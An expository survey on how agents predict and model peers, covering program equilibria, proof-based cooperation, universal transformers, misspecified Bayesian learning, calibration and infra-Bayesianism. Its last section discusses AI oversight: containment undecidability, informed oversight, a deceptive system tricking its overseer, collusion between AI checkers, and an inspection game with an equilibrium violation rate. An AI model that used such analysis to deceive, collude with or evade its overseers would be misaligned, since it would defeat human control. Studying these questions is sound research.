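Cooperating with the program yields a payoff of 3, so it is the best response even when ε is one half. A small ε is useful only against opponents who defect regardless, and it takes more time. With ε at 0.05, a player with time for 100 runs will almost never run out.

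These averages count runs rather than steps, so they leave out the overhead of simulation, which can be large. If each program in the chain interprets the next one's code step by step, the slowdowns multiply. At ε = 0.05, each further level is 5 per cent less likely than the one before. If each level is also more than about 5 per cent slower than the one before, the average running time is infinite, even though every chain eventually ends. The programs can avoid this by having the computer run the opponent's code directly. Oesterheld also suggests that a program that recognises its opponent as another of the same kind can draw the length of the chain at random and skip the simulations, since every level copies the move below it.

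With three or more players, this program may never finish, as described earlier, and simulating one randomly chosen opponent isn't enough. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which all three players get 6 if they cooperate. Player 2 can gain by defecting unless both other players punish the defection, which lowers player 2's payoff to 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

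In their solution, all the programs share a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is 0, the program moves immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, with one or more numbers removed from the start of the sequence. The simulated programs find a lower count, so no chain of simulations is longer than T. The results resemble the record of a repeated game, and the program can use all of it to decide whom to punish.

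The programs always finish if T is finite, but they may take a very long time. In a game with n players, a program with count T sets off (n + 1)ᵀ runs, including its own. With three players and T = 19, the average for ε = 0.05, that is about 275 billion runs. But only 57 of the simulations are different, so a computer that stores their results needs to run each one only once.

With the shared sequence, these programs can support any combination of average payoffs that the players could achieve, as long as each player gets more than the payoff the others could hold that player to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without the sequence, no programs that rely on simulation can achieve everything that comparing code can. Simulation without the sequence can still match comparing code in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, as in the three-player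 example.

Kovarik (2024) considers agents who watch a simulation of their own situation together before they act. The simulated agents watch a further simulation, and so on, with a small chance at each level that the simulation fails. This setup is strategically equivalent to repeating the original game indefinitely, even for an agent who doesn't know whether it is in a simulation. The players are predictable in both cases because cooperation is stable in the repeated game, and nobody has to foresee a move that an opponent wants to hide.

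### Proofs about an opponent

A program can also predict another by proving something about its code. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers FairBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

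Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen when they met, and none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Each program seems to be waiting for the other, and most expected both searches to run out and both programs to defect.

*Löb's theorem* explains this. If a proof system such as ordinary arithmetic can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that two FairBots with unlimited searches cooperate. If P is provable, both will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true. This follows from their code and can be proved in the system, so by Löb's theorem the system can also prove P.

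Real programs can't search without limit, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Let P(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a length g(k) that is much smaller than k but much larger than the number of digits in k. Construct a sentence S(k) that states: "If S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then P(k) is true."
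2. Suppose S(k) has such a proof. Checking it yields another short proof, of the fact that S(k) has a short proof. Together with S(k), this fact implies P(k). The whole argument takes fewer than k characters, so both FairBots would find a proof of P(k) and cooperate.
3. Step 2 shows that if S(k) has a short proof, P(k) is true. That is exactly what S(k) states, so step 2 proves S(k). The argument is the same for every k, and applying it to one particular k adds little more than the digits of k. For large k the result is shorter than g(k), so S(k) does have a short proof, and P(k) is true.

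If k is 10¹⁰⁰, writing it down takes only 333 binary digits. This is how each FairBot can predict the other without following the other's search, which might be extremely long. The two programs don't need the same code or the same limit. Critch proves that any two programs that cooperate whenever they find such a proof will cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough, allowing for the length of the opponent's code.

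The theorem limits the length of proofs but not the time needed to find them. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters, so a program can't try them all. A practical FairBot would have to try likely arguments first, such as the one above. In matching pennies, even an unlimited search doesn't help, because no method of prediction can work for both players at once.

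Prediction can also fail when a program's behaviour is quite simple. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Its match against FairBot, which some papers call DupocBot, was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled it with a "transposition argument". Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. The swap therefore turns any proof that CupodBot cooperates with FairBot into an equally long proof that FairBot defects against CupodBot. If FairBot found the first proof, it would cooperate, but the second would prove that it defects. This can't happen in a system that proves only true statements, so neither program finds the proof it is looking for. FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

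People can follow this argument and predict both moves, but neither program can prove those predictions within its limit. The argument assumes that the proof system never proves a false statement, and the programs have no short proof of this assumption. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

Programs that simulate their opponents can cooperate with programs that search for proofs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that a FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, forms a cooperative equilibrium with a program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If FairBot provably cooperates, then so does the program that copies it, and FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of this. By Löb's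 theorem, it follows that both programs cooperate.

Proof search and simulation suit different opponents. Filan points out that two FairBots need to find only one proof, while the simulating programs take longer the smaller ε is. But Oesterheld doubts that one can prove much about most programs in practice, and Cooper and colleagues make the same point about large neural networks. Simulation works even if nobody understands the code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program, which gives up the guarantees of both methods.

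Often a player can't see the opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to programs that receive only a probability distribution over the programs they may be facing. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information about the opponent led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in a simulated evolution where successful programs spread. They see this as a risk as well as a benefit, since cooperation between AI systems that are supposed to check each other would be collusion.

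### Transformers that simulate transformers

Most of today's language models are *transformers*, neural networks that process a text in a fixed number of layers. This limits the computation a transformer can do in each pass through the text. It represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, whose length is the network's *width*. In each layer, several *attention heads* determine how much information each piece takes from the others. Whether a class of transformers has a universal member again depends on overhead.

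*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) constructs a single transformer that can simulate every transformer of a given size and number of heads and layers. Its internal weights are fixed, and only the embedding, the table that turns the input into lists of numbers, depends on the transformer being simulated. The embedding plays the role of the program that a universal Turing machine reads. The simulation is exact for inputs of every length, but the basic result covers only transformers that consist entirely of attention.

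The construction writes the target's weights into the embedding. The fixed weights are all 0 or 1, and they select the right block of numbers at each stage. With one head per layer, the required width grows only in proportion to the number of layers. With H heads in each of L layers, information can take Hᴸ paths through the network, one for every way of choosing a head in each layer, and each path needs its own block.

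| Heads per layer | Layers | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 | 12 | About 9 trillion |

The simulator needs a width of 1,024 for a target with 2 heads, 3 layers, 30 numbers per input symbol and 28 per head. The construction is impractically large for a target with 12 heads and 12 layers. Liu and colleagues prove that any simulator that reproduces the attention patterns of a target with H heads and L layers needs a width of at least H to the power L/2, even if the target uses only one number per symbol. With 12 heads and 12 layers, that is about 3 million. A simulator that works differently might be smaller, but whether one exists is an open question.

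The exact result extends to some other components of real transformers, but these require still more width. It fails for the usual form of layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers and then adds a learned constant. Every embedding maps an input of all zeros to zeros, so the fixed transformer gives the same output whichever embedding is used, while the targets can give any output, depending on their constants.

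Liu and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights is universal with probability 1 if it is wide enough. This doesn't mean that training will find the right embedding. They tested this on tasks where the network has to find the previous occurrence of a symbol, read the symbol after it, and repeat these steps several times. Guessing gives the right answer on these tasks 20 per cent of the time.

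| Task and network | 0/1 weights, fixed | Random weights, fixed | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two repetitions, attention only | 33.2% | 30.5% | 51.8% |
| Four repetitions, attention only | 39.4% | 35.2% | 95.6% |
| Four repetitions, with layer normalisation and residual connections | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

In the first two columns, only the embedding and the output table were trained. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results without normalisation to the difficulty of training, not to a lack of capacity. The networks learned to solve a task rather than to imitate a particular transformer, so these results don't measure how well one network can learn to predict another.

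*On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (2025) gives an earlier construction that exactly simulates transformers with non-linear components as well as attention, but only those with a single layer. A transformer can also be used as a general-purpose computer that runs the target's code, but Liu and colleagues note that this approach gives no guarantee about the simulator's size.

The fixed universal transformer has as many layers as the transformers it simulates, so it needs no more sequential steps than they do. All of the overhead is in its width, so it is wider than any transformer it is built to simulate. Simulating it by the same method would take an even wider transformer.

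## When the true process lies outside the class

A predictor with limited resources usually can't model systems as large as itself, so the class of models available to it leaves them out. Statisticians call a class *misspecified* if it doesn't contain the process that generates the data. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that classes are almost always misspecified in practice, and that collecting more data generally doesn't help. Although enough data will outweigh a bad prior, the predictor still can't learn a hypothesis that its class leaves out.

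### Beliefs that settle on the nearest wrong answer

Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 and that it is 0.6. The *relative entropy* of a hypothesis is the average extra log loss per flip from forecasting with it instead of with the truth. For a fair coin and a hypothesis θ, it is

½ ln(0.5/θ) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − θ)).

The loss is about 0.087 nats per flip for 0.3 and 0.020 for 0.6 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The difference, 0.067, is how far the log odds move toward 0.6 per flip, on average. The table assumes equal prior weights and that exactly half the flips come up heads.

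| Flips | Odds in favour of 0.6 | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.498 |
| 50 | 28 to 1 | 0.590 |
| 100 | 794 to 1 | 0.600 |

After ten flips the forecast is almost exactly right, because the two errors cancel. More data then make the forecast worse, and the learner becomes certain of 0.6, which is off by 0.1. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under suitable conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the members of the class with the lowest relative entropy. The mixture bound still holds, so the learner's total loss is never more than 1 bit above that of the hypothesis 0.6. But that hypothesis loses about 29 bits more per thousand flips than the truth does.

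The learner can also become nearly certain of one hypothesis when all of them are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which the coin is fair and the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 10,000 flips, a lead of 100 for heads or tails is ordinary, and it puts the odds at 2²⁰⁰ to 1. The lead switches sides infinitely often, so the learner keeps becoming nearly certain of one hypothesis and then of the other.

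Estimates of uncertainty also become unreliable. Jewson explains that a Bayesian's 95 per cent intervals normally contain the right value in about 95 per cent of large samples, but not when the model is wrong. For example, if a model assumes that measurement errors are half their real size, its 95 per cent intervals contain the true average only about 67 per cent of the time, however large the sample.

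### When updating misses the best member

When Berk's conditions don't hold, Bayesian updating can move away from the best available model, as Grünwald and van Ommen showed by simulating a simple problem. The task is to predict a number from up to 50 inputs, of which only four matter. About half the data points are "easy", with every input and the number itself equal to zero. The others contain random noise. The only error in the models is the assumption that the noise is equally large everywhere. The class contains the correct formula for the average of the number, given the inputs.

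As data came in, the learner nevertheless gave more and more weight to complicated models with useless inputs. Over the first 100 data points, its average squared error was about three times that of the best member. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50, which suggests that it would never recover with infinitely many. Grünwald and Langford had already proved that permanent failure can occur in a more artificial classification problem.

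This happens because a mixture of bad models can have a lower log loss than the best single model. In the coin example, putting one third of the weight on the hypothesis 0.3 and two thirds on 0.6 gives exactly the forecast for a fair coin, which is better than either hypothesis alone. Updating soon destroys this balance when there are only two hypotheses, but in a large class, new bad models can keep replacing old ones. The forecasts then have a low log loss while most of the weight is on models that are poor at the actual task. Grünwald and van Ommen argue that this can't happen if the class contains every mixture of its members, which is a form of closure. In their problem, however, the class would need to include models with noise of every possible shape, which they consider impractical.

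Their fix is to slow learning by raising each hypothesis's probability for the data to a power η, the *learning rate*, before updating. With η = 1/2, the odds after 100 flips in the table would be 28 to 1 instead of 794 to 1. Their method, SafeBayes, tries several rates on the data. For each rate, it adds up the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the learner's current beliefs, then chooses the rate with the lowest total. A good average forecast therefore can't make up for hypotheses that predict badly on their own. In one experiment, it chose a rate of about 0.4. SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong, and usually only slightly worse when the model was right.

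Grünwald had proved in 2012 that a version of SafeBayes converges to the best member if the probabilities any two members give an outcome never differ by more than a fixed factor. This restores the convergence that Berk's theorem guarantees but doesn't add any models to the class, so the learner in the coin example would still end up at 0.6. Jewson describes more recent methods that choose the rate to make the intervals accurate, or replace log loss with a measure that a few extreme data points can't dominate. A single rate generally can't correct the uncertainty about several quantities at once.

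### Equilibrium between players with wrong models

Unlike a coin, another player reacts to a learner's beliefs. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium for players whose classes may all leave out the truth. Each player's strategy is a best response to beliefs that give weight only to the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy. Which hypotheses those are depends on what the players do, so strategies and beliefs have to be consistent with each other. The definition includes Nash equilibrium as a special case when the players' models are correct.

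Suppose the first player in matching pennies, who wins when the coins match, considers only the hypotheses that the second plays heads with probability 0.3 or 0.6. The second player has a correct model of the first. The two hypotheses fit equally well when the second player plays heads about 44.7 per cent of the time. If the second player played heads more often, the first would become sure of 0.6 and always play heads, and the second would switch to tails. The reverse would happen if the second player played heads less often, so in equilibrium the second player plays heads at this rate. The first player gives the hypothesis 0.6 a weight of two thirds, and so expects heads half the time, and also plays heads half the time.

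The first player wins half the rounds but could win 55 per cent by always playing tails. If the first player's class contained the second player's strategy, the first player's forecast would converge to 44.7 per cent, showing that tails is the better choice. A Berk-Nash equilibrium guarantees only that each player's beliefs are the best their class allows. Esponda and Pouzo also derive the definition from a model of players who learn, so it is a prediction about where learning may lead as well as a test of consistency.

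### Competing with a pool of experts

A learner can also try to do nearly as well as the best of a pool of forecasters or strategies, called *experts*, instead of looking for a true hypothesis. Its *regret* is its total loss minus that of the expert that turns out to be best. The log-loss bound for Bayesian mixtures bounds regret, and Sterkenburg notes that a field now studies such guarantees. They hold on every sequence, including one designed by an adversary.

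An adversary can do more damage when we count wrong guesses instead of log loss. Suppose a player uses a deterministic program to guess the opponent's move in 10,000 rounds of matching pennies. An opponent who knows the program can make every guess wrong. Yet one of the two experts "always heads" and "always tails" is wrong at most 5,000 times.

The program can limit its wrong guesses by randomising. In each round, it picks one of the two experts at random, with probability proportional to the expert's weight, and copies that expert's guess. It then lowers the weight of any expert that was wrong by about 2 per cent. If the opponent can't foresee the random draws, the program's expected number of wrong guesses over 10,000 rounds exceeds the better expert's by at most 59. With N experts and T rounds, a well-chosen reduction in weight keeps the excess to at most √(T ln N / 2), which is 186 for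 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds.

The guarantee is weak because it compares strategies only on the moves the opponent actually made. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Against any given move, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating. The regret relative to "always defect" is therefore at least the number of times the learner cooperated, so a learner with low regret must defect in nearly every round. Against tit-for-tat, it then gets about 1 per round. An agent with an accurate model of tit-for-tat would cooperate and get 3, but the regret calculation ignores how tit-for-tat would have responded to different moves.

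The guarantees also weaken when the learner sees only the results of its own choices. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that regret then grows with the square root of the number of policies in the pool, so a hundred times as many policies means ten times the regret. If the pool is infinite, there may be no guarantee. They add that when actions also change the state of the environment, learning without a true hypothesis usually requires an infeasible amount of data.

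### Calibrated forecasts

A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which the forecast is 70 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. Calibration requires no hypothesis about the weather, and every Bayesian is certain of being calibrated in the long run. But in 1985 David Oakes proved that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence. Philip Dawid gave a simple counterexample the same year, with the same construction as Putnam's. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. Then the frequency of rain is 100 per cent for forecasts below 50 per cent and zero for all others.

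In a 1998 paper, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on every sequence, to any desired precision. One such method uses only the forecasts 0, 10, 20, ..., 100 per cent. For each forecast, it keeps a tally of how many days given that forecast were rainy, minus the number the forecast implied. The tally for 0 per cent can't be negative, and the tally for 100 per cent can't be positive. So either some tally is zero, and the method uses that forecast, or a positive tally is next to a negative one.

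Suppose the tally is +3 at 40 per cent and −6 at 50 per cent. The method then chooses 40 per cent with probability 2/3 and 50 per cent with probability 1/3. Rain would increase the error at 40 per cent and reduce it at 50, and a dry day would do the opposite. The error at 50 per cent is twice as large but half as likely to change, so the expected effects on the total squared error nearly cancel, whatever the weather. The remaining error is about the size of the gap between forecasts, so a finer grid makes it smaller.

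The adversary may know the forecasting method and its probabilities, but it must choose the weather before the forecaster randomly draws a forecast. Randomising protects the forecaster for the same reason that a coin flip protects a player in matching pennies. This protection disappears if the adversary sees the forecast before acting, as people do when they react to a published forecast.

Calibration is also a weak requirement. If rain and sun alternate daily forever, a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern. Even so, Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that if all players choose best responses to calibrated forecasts of one another, the long-run frequencies of their joint moves approach a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a pattern that a mediator could produce by privately recommending moves that each player would want to follow, as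 drivers want to follow a traffic light. This result is weaker than the convergence to Nash equilibrium of players with a grain of truth, but it requires neither a closed class nor a shared oracle. It is consistent with Foster and Young's impossibility theorem, because calibration concerns long-run frequencies and not the probability of each next move.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

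Even if a peer is too complex to model completely, a simple hypothesis may describe some of its habits. Kosoy proposed letting beliefs rule out some behaviour without assigning exact probabilities to the rest. This proposal led to *infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. They presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the names Diffractor and Vanessa. Their example of a partial hypothesis is "every other bit is a 0", which leaves the remaining bits unconstrained.

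In the simplest version, each hypothesis is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives the example of an urn for which the agent knows only the lowest and highest possible probability of drawing a red ball. If these are 20 and 50 per cent, an agent that plans for the worst will spend at most 20 dollars on a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the ball is red.

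Suppose an opponent in matching pennies plays heads in every even round and uses some unknown, very powerful program in the odd ones. The player trying to match can hypothesize "heads in even rounds, anything in odd rounds". The best worst-case strategy is then to play heads in even rounds and flip a coin in odd rounds, which wins three quarters of the rounds on average. This works even if the opponent can simulate the player, as long as the opponent can't predict the coin flips.

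An agent can have a prior over many such partial hypotheses and learn which are true. It aims to do nearly as well, in the long run, as an agent that knew the true hypothesis and planned for the worst case it allows. The class must still contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can describe only part of the process. In exchange, the agent has no assurance that it will exploit regularities that none of its hypotheses describes. The long-run guarantee also concerns one agent's payoff and doesn't imply that several such agents reach an equilibrium.

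Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating one. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first of two possible environments, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" after tails is clearly right. The table shows the expected reward, before the flip, for each answer the agent might plan to give after heads.

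| Answer after heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails". But if the agent considers only what can still happen once it has seen heads, both answers have a worst case of 0, and it has no reason to keep to its plan. It must remember what it would have gained if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses therefore attach such a number to each distribution, along with a scale factor for how well the distribution predicted the data.

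*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, built for very small problems. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better-looking option occasionally carries a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

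| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes, but it has no advantage over a Bayesian with an accurate prior. In safe worlds, each choice of the worse option adds 0.4 to the agent's regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 means it chose that option 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on regret still grow in proportion to time, so the agent's caution may keep adding to its regret indefinitely.

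Theoretical work has found better rates for some classes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) analyses set-valued hypotheses by how much regret each can cause while remaining hard to distinguish from the learner's current estimate. Kosoy and Pathak study hypotheses consisting of linear equations that the average outcome of each choice must satisfy. For example, a hypothesis might fix the sum of two quantities and let an adversary divide it between them differently in every round.

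The learner starts by assuming that only a few average outcomes are possible, and makes the choice whose worst case among them is best. When the observed averages fall outside this range, it widens the range, so it never has to learn about possibilities the adversary doesn't use. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a simple version has a regret of about T^(2/3) after T rounds, and a refined version about √T. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 for the simple version and 1,000 for the refined one. No learner can improve on √T by more than these factors.

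The refined learner also runs in polynomial time, which no reflective oracle does. Kosoy and Pathak describe the grain of truth problem as open despite the progress with reflective oracles, because they want a general and natural class that contains its own learners. Their method doesn't supply one, and it covers single repeated choices, not long plans. They also prove that several small extensions of their hypotheses make the learner's task NP-hard, so a fast method for any of them would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. An agent doesn't need a complete model of a peer if it can leave part of the peer's behaviour open, but an agent with limited time can use only some kinds of partial description.

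## What an AI overseer must know about a system of equal capability

An *overseer* is a person or system that judges another system's behaviour to approve, correct or stop it. How accurately it must model that system depends on what it has to judge. Suppose one AI system writes a computer program, and another of equal capability decides whether to install it. The overseer might try to predict everything its peer will ever write. By the diagonal argument, this is impossible if the peer can work out the prediction and react to it. The overseer might instead try to learn everything its peer knows about this program, including any flaw the peer has noticed. Or it might check only the program and ignore how the peer came to write it.

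### Does undecidability rule out oversight?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no program could reliably stop a superintelligent one from doing harm. Its *harming problem* is to determine, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm people. Take any Turing machine T and input I, and write a program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I. An algorithm for the harming problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. To apply this result to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent system could simulate a universal Turing machine.

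The proof shows that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that this result applies only to arbitrary programs. An overseer needs an answer about the program in front of it and can refuse permission when it can't find one. If it approves only programs that come with a valid proof of harmlessness, it will reject some harmless programs but won't approve a harmful one, as long as the proof uses the right definition of harm. The assumption about universal machines doesn't change this. A computer without a network connection can run any program that fits in its memory, but we can be certain that none of them will send an email.

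*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building only systems that always halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and an overseer could in principle check the output for each one. This makes the problem decidable but not practical, since an input of only 300 bits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest assembling systems from components with proven properties, or running a judge on every output and replacing any output that fails with a default that passes. With such a judge, the overseer doesn't have to predict anything, but writing a judge that captures what people want is hard.

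Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted classes because a superintelligent system would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that halting helps only with one fixed system at a time. A system that rewrites itself may turn into any of infinitely many others, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding a second AI as supervisor wouldn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would also be general and need its own supervisor.

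These results are again about all programs at once, but an overseer can examine each rewrite before it takes effect and block those it can't clear. Gumbau Mezquita discusses similar safeguards and argues that each sacrifices the system's freedom to change, the speed of checking, or the certainty of the guarantee. The theorems seem best read as showing what must be given up for oversight. The argument about an endless series of supervisors is weaker, because it assumes that an auditor must be as general as what it audits. A short program that always halts can check mathematical proofs that took far more ability to find.

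The order of events also matters. The contrarian programs in earlier sections defeat a predictor by running it and then doing something other than what it predicts. If an overseer instead judges the peer's output after it is produced but before it takes effect, the peer has no prediction to contradict. Similarly, a player in matching pennies who sees the other's coin before choosing always wins.

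### Knowing what the other system knows

An overseer may not be able to judge an output just by looking at it. Suppose it rewards a system for writing original stories, and the system copies a passage from an obscure book. Even an overseer more intelligent than the system may not notice if it hasn't read the book. Researchers call this the *informed oversight* problem. One attempted solution is to show the overseer the system's thought processes as well as its output, but as the article *informed oversight* notes, the overseer must then understand something about how the system thinks.

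In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, defined what makes an overseer sufficiently informed. The definition compares the beliefs of an overseer A with those of a computation C that A judges. A answers questions, and its answers are taken as its beliefs. C may not answer questions, or may answer them dishonestly, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, one can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it considers good.

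It would be too much to require A's beliefs to be more accurate than C's about everything, because even a true piece of evidence makes some beliefs less accurate. Christiano instead asks which of the two an outside observer would trust. Let X be any quantity with a limited range, A(X) the overseer's estimate of it, and Φ some simple fact about the beliefs of A and C. The observer considers A better informed than C if, for every such X and Φ,

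E[X | Φ] = E[A(X) | Φ],

where E stands for the observer's expectation. Whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, its best estimate of X is its best estimate of what A believes about X. Suppose A puts the probability of a flaw in a program at 10 per cent, while C's internal workings suggest a belief of 90 per cent. If the observer knows both figures and still says 10 per cent, the condition holds. If the observer moves to 60 per cent, it thinks C knows something that A doesn't.

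No fixed overseer can be better informed than every computation, so Christiano allows a different overseer, A[C], for each computation C. He calls this family of overseers *ascription universal* if A[C] is better informed than C for every C. Ideally, A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine is only somewhat slower than the machines it runs.

Christiano argues that such an overseer is sufficient. The overseer rewards each action with its estimate of how good the action is, and training produces a system that chooses the action with the highest reward, so the overseer must expect the chosen action to be better than the alternatives. The observer trusts the overseer's estimate even after learning what the system believes, so the observer expects the same. In particular, if the system has a plan to trick the overseer, the observer doesn't expect the plan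 to work. The argument assumes that training succeeds and that the system behaves the same way afterwards.

The definition doesn't work for two equals that oversee each other. If each were better informed than the other, an observer who learned that one puts X at 0.3 and the other at 0.7 would have to estimate X at both 0.3 and 0.7. The observer can avoid this contradiction only by being sure that the two never disagree. When a commenter asked how much simpler C has to be, Christiano replied that the aim was for an overseer with k times the budget of a similar system to be better informed than that system, for some constant k above 1.

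Other comments on Christiano's post raise several difficulties:

- *The observer's private knowledge.* An observer who has just thought of a random number knows something the overseer can't, so the condition fails. A commenter suggested requiring only that A's estimate of X leave nothing more to learn about X from the beliefs of A and C. Christiano replied with a counterexample. Suppose a coin that only the observer has seen determines which of two quantities X is, and A estimates them at 0.2 and 0.8. A's estimate of X is then 0.5, but an observer who hears both estimates can do better.
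- *The observer's ignorance.* One could choose an observer who knows less, but a commenter asked why anyone should trust that observer's verdict. Christiano's answer is that if someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI system to turn out well, then a chemist should also be fairly reassured, although the system might still cause an accident that the chemist would have foreseen. Christiano regards this dependence on a point of view as a flaw in the definition.
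- *Ambiguous beliefs.* Another commenter objected that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a system believes. Christiano doesn't claim that it does, and requires the overseer to be better informed under every reasonable interpretation. Arbitrary interpretations do no harm, because there is no reason to expect the beliefs they ascribe to be accurate.

Christiano also points out a problem when X depends on the overseer's beliefs, as in the liar machine's question about itself. If X is 1 when A's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise, an observer who knows the exact estimate will disagree with A. The definition therefore allows only facts that still hold after a small enough change in A's beliefs, and an observer can't learn the exact estimate from them.

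Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, raised a further objection in *nuances with ascription universality*. Suppose we replace a deceptive system with a table that lists its answer to every question. The table does no reasoning, so an overseer that looks only for beliefs in the table's workings may find none, although the answers are as harmful as before. Training could produce something similar in a real network. The overseer must therefore also be better informed than the process that created the system. Christiano's definition allows this, since C can be the whole training process, but the overseer then has much more to understand.

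It isn't clear that any practical overseer meets the definition. The hardest cases are methods that training found by trial and error, which work for reasons nobody understands. If such a method simulates a room atom by atom, the overseer must work out which atoms make up people before it can know what the simulation implies about them. Christiano is more optimistic about systems that redesign themselves, because an overseer that understands why a system trusts its new method of reasoning can trust the method for the same reasons. But he thinks none of the practical proposals, such as debates between AI systems that can inspect C, would be universal without further ideas.

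### An inspection game

Even an overseer that knows its peer's strategy exactly may not know what the peer will do next. An *inspection game* with invented numbers illustrates this. In each round, the overseer can audit the peer, which lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and always reveals any violation. An undetected violation lowers the overseer's payoff by 10. The peer gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 8 from a detected one. The first number in each cell is the overseer's payoff.

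| | Other system complies | Other system violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer audits** | −1, 0 | −1, −8 |
| **Overseer doesn't audit** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

As in matching pennies, no pair of definite choices is stable, so in equilibrium both sides randomise and each is indifferent between its two options. If the overseer audits with probability a and the other system commits a violation with probability v, the other system is indifferent when 2(1 − a) = 8a, which gives a = 0.2. The overseer is indifferent when the loss from an audit equals the expected damage without one, so 1 = 10v and v = 0.1. A violation goes undetected in 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent, of rounds.

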